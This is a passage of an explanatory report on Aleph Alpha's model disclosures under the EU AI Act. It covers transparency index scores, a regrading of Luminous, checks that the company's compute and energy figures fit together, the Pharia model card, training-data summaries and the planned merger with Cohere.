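The compute threshold probably helped Aleph Alpha more than any other change. Luminous was trained with roughly 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, about one-fortieth of the threshold, so the duties on risks, evaluations and testing, where it had scored 1 point out of 12, would not have applied by default. Aleph Alpha and its co-signatories had rejected this kind of threshold in October, arguing that computing power has no bearing on a model's risk.

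Providers of closed models of any size still had to give downstream providers documentation. Sohn (2024), who worked on legal matters at Aleph Alpha, told an audience in June 2024 that a company could supply the information through a model card, a service description or the terms of a contract.

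## What Aleph Alpha disclosed after the study

Eleven months after coming last in the Stanford study, Luminous tied for second place in another ranking by some of the same researchers. That ranking, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, with one point for each yes. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) gave Luminous 75 points in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*. Only StarCoder, an openly released model for writing code, scored higher, with 85. The average was 58, and GPT-4 scored 49.

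### The 2024 transparency index

The index has 32 questions about the resources that go into a model, 33 about the model itself and 35 about its distribution and use. One question is whether the developer discloses the wages of the people who label or write its training data.

For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched the internet for information, much as they had for the AI Act study. For the May 2024 edition, they asked the companies for it. They invited 19 developers, and 14, including Aleph Alpha, submitted reports in February. Cohere declined. Two researchers scored each report independently, and in April the companies contested scores and added information. Each company approved the final version of its report before publication.

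This procedure explains part of the difference between 5 out of 48 and 75 out of 100. About half of Aleph Alpha's points came from information it had not published before. The other half, roughly 37 points, matched the average score in the October 2023 edition, so the company's existing documentation no longer looked unusually thin. Bommasani and colleagues also wrote that they scored generously and usually rounded up when a disclosure deserved half a point. After their makers filled in the answers themselves, Luminous and Jurassic-2, two of the three lowest scorers in the June 2023 AI Act study, tied for second place with 75. Jurassic-2 had scored 8 out of 48 in that study.

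Luminous got every available point for compute, capabilities and distribution. It got 5 of 7 for labour. Aleph Alpha disclosed that it employed all its data workers directly in Germany, under German labour law. Luminous did worst on mitigations, with 1 of 5, and on the model's effects in the world, with 2 of 7.

The paper's text lists Aleph Alpha among three developers with at least 6 of the 10 points for data, but its chart gives Luminous only 4. The chart is probably right, because it gives 6 to AI21 Labs, which the text leaves out. The text may name Aleph Alpha by mistake in place of AI21 Labs.

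### Regrading Luminous by the 2023 rubrics

In its report for the index, Aleph Alpha gave these figures for its largest model, Luminous Supreme:

- 2.98 × 10²³ FLOPs of training compute
- 12 weeks of training on 512 Nvidia A100 chips, owned by Aleph Alpha and Oracle
- 93 megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy and 6.45 tonnes of CO2
- 3.9 terabytes of training data, or 1 trillion tokens

It did not disclose the sources of the data, their copyright status or their licences.

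The table applies *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance* to these disclosures. The new grades are the author's own, and the Stanford researchers might well have graded some rows differently.

| Duty | Score in 2023 | Regraded | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data sources | 0 | 1 | A generic description of a multilingual corpus, with a total size but no named sources |
| Data governance | 0 | 0 | The figures reveal nothing about how the company vetted its data |
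| Copyrighted data | 0 | 0 | Copyright status undisclosed |
| Compute | 1 | 4 | Model size, training time and chips, total FLOPs, owners of the hardware |
| Energy | 0 | 2 | Energy use and emissions |
| Total (of 20) | 1 | 7 | |

The compute grade is the most secure, since Aleph Alpha disclosed all four items on the scale. The energy grade could be higher if a grader also credited an account of how the company measured or reduced its energy use. The point for data sources is the most doubtful, because the description of the corpus was already public when the graders gave it no points in 2023.

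If the other seven rows stayed the same, Luminous's total would rise from 5 to 11. Its 7 points for data, compute and energy would match Cohere's Command, the best closed model in those areas in the 2023 study, but would still be well below the lowest open model's 13.

In 2023 Bommasani and colleagues thought adequate disclosure of data and compute would be commercially feasible if providers acted together, under industry standards or regulation. Aleph Alpha's later disclosures strongly support this view for compute and energy. The company, which was fairly small, published the figures within a few months of the researchers' request, before any law required it to, and kept its model closed.

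The evidence is much weaker for data. Among the 14 developers in the 2024 index, only the group behind StarCoder earned points for disclosing the copyright and licence status of its data. The average score for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20 percent to 7 percent. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to the legal risk for companies whose data might contain copyrighted or private material, a risk that is much smaller when disclosing a chip count. It is therefore unclear whether a company selling a closed, general-purpose language model could have earned full marks for copyright without risking lawsuits.

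Aleph Alpha said it would not share the training data itself because German copyright law required it to delete the data after use. That may justify withholding the texts, but it doesn't explain why the company could not publish a list of their sources.

### Checking the figures against each other

With this many figures, anyone can test whether they fit together. The compute figures do. Twelve weeks is 2,016 hours, so 512 chips running throughout would give

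512 × 2,016 ≈ 1.03 million chip-hours.

Dividing 2.98 × 10²³ operations by that time gives about 80 trillion operations per second for each chip. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. The chips would therefore have run at about 26 percent of their peak, which is not unusual for a large training run.

The energy figure is harder to reconcile:

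93 million watt-hours ÷ 1.03 million chip-hours ≈ 90 watts per chip.

An A100 is rated at 250 to 400 watts, depending on the version, and the rest of the server and the cooling also use electricity. Writer, another company in the index, reported 812 MWh for 1,024 A100s over 74 days, or about 446 watts per chip. At that rate, training Luminous Supreme would have taken about 460 MWh, five times what Aleph Alpha reported.

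There are several possible explanations, and the published figures don't show which is right. The 93 MWh may cover only part of the training, or only some of the hardware, such as the chips Aleph Alpha owned. The company may have assumed too little power per chip when it estimated the energy, or someone may have made an arithmetic error. The 12 weeks may also include long periods when many chips stood idle, but then the compute figure would need explaining too. At 400 watts per chip, 93 MWh is enough for only about 230,000 chip-hours, and each chip would have had to run faster than its theoretical peak to reach 2.98 × 10²³ operations in that time.

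The emissions figure may have the same problem. Together, the emissions and energy figures imply about 69 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, which is plausible for mostly low-carbon electricity. But if Aleph Alpha calculated emissions from the energy figure, any error in that figure would carry over.

The amount of training data doesn't quite match the reported compute either. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens would take 4.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, about 40 percent more than the reported figure. Perhaps the company trained the model on only part of the collection.

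Writer, like Aleph Alpha, published inconsistent figures. The index paper lists 910,000 chip-hours for Writer, but 1,024 chips running for 74 days would total twice that.

Under both the index and the 2023 rubric, a company earns points for stating a figure, whether or not it is right. Aleph Alpha's score of 2 for energy therefore means that it published two numbers, and neither the company nor Stanford has shown that they are accurate. Publication did at least make the discrepancy visible, whereas in June 2023 there were no figures to check.

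### Doubts about Luminous and the move to Pharia

The harshest criticism of the 2024 result came from the European Open Source AI Index, a Dutch-funded project that grades AI models on openness. Its staff had considered listing Luminous but could not find the model. In February 2025, with the demos and documentation gone, Dingemanse said Luminous was "certainly not a transparent" model, wondered "whether Luminous was ever a functioning LLM at all", and suggested that Aleph Alpha might have built it on another provider's model.

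Luminous does seem to have worked, despite the suspicion that it never did. Aleph Alpha had published benchmark results for it, Heidelberg had used it in a public chatbot, and Bommasani and colleagues recorded that some customers received the model's weights (its trained parameters) to run on their own computers. A closed model like Luminous is hard to find because its maker doesn't offer it for download. Dingemanse is more persuasive on transparency. Luminous had come close to the top of the index based on Aleph Alpha's own account, and less than a year later outsiders had no working model on which to test that account.

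By then Aleph Alpha had released a successor that outsiders could test. Pharia-1-LLM-7B, published in August 2024, has 7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as Luminous Supreme. Anyone can download it, but the licence allows only non-commercial research and education, so commercial customers need a separate agreement. The licence's restrictions probably disqualify the model from the final Act's exemption for free and open-source models.

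The model card, Aleph Alpha's *Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control*, covers much of what the Stanford graders had found missing for Luminous. It describes 7.7 trillion tokens of training data collected up to April 2023, partly from public datasets derived from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and explains how the company removed duplicates and filtered out low-quality pages. It also addresses the duty on member states by stating that Aleph Alpha offers the same models in every EU country unless legal restrictions apply.

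The card also reports a safety test in which testers tried to provoke harmful answers. The basic version of Pharia gave unsafe answers 35 percent of the time. A second version, which Aleph Alpha had trained further to reduce such risks, did so 8.9 percent of the time, against 5.1 percent for a comparable model from Mistral and 3.0 percent for one from Meta.

Aleph Alpha marketed Pharia as "transparent and compliant". According to the model card, the company trained Pharia in line with EU and national law, including copyright and privacy law. Maginative's *Aleph Alpha Releases Pharia* reports that the company also said it designed the models to meet the AI Act's coming obligations. The Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so in 2024 this was a statement of intent that no regulator could test.

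The European Open Source AI Index found "a fair bit of documentation" in Pharia's model card but no detailed account of the training data. Dingemanse placed Pharia in the middle of the index, as a model with open weights that is not truly open source.

### The EU code of practice and training-data summaries

In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet the Act's duties. Aleph Alpha signed it that summer. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Aleph Alpha's announcement, *A Signature and a Stance*, does not single out any chapter, but the safety and security chapter has little bearing on the company because its known models are far below the compute threshold for systemic risk. By the rule of thumb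 above, Pharia took about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, roughly a thirtieth of that threshold.

In the announcement, Aleph Alpha wrote that "progress does not come from resisting rules, but from engaging with them", which contrasts with its lobbying in 2023. Its position on transparency had changed less. It praised openness "especially toward downstream providers, modifiers and public authorities", much as Andrulis had before the Bundestag.

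The final Act still entitles the public to one document, a summary of the training data. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 models should have had one. It graded most of those it assessed at about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, and most of those using Common Crawl didn't specify which version.

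The lab's post does not mention Aleph Alpha, and it is unclear whether the company has published a summary. Pharia-1 would not need one until August 2027, the deadline for models released before August 2025. Any newer general-purpose model from the company would already need one. The description in Pharia's card might serve as a start, but "public datasets, derived from Common Crawl" is about as vague as the summaries the lab criticised.

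### The merger with Cohere

Another company may end up responsible for that summary. Aleph Alpha and Cohere announced plans to merge in April 2026 and signed an agreement on 16 September. The deal is reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). It still needed regulatory approval when the companies signed (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*), and it is unclear whether they have since completed it.

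The combined company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, as Soltys reported, and the Heidelberg office will focus on research. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, plans to invest €500 million and supply computing power, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). The same report put Aleph Alpha's 2023 revenue at under €1 million and Cohere's 2026 annual recurring revenue at $240 million.

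Aleph Alpha's recent record may be a poor guide to what the merged company will publish, because Cohere's management is in charge. Cohere disclosed more than Aleph Alpha in 2023, but it did not take part in the 2024 index, in which Luminous did well.
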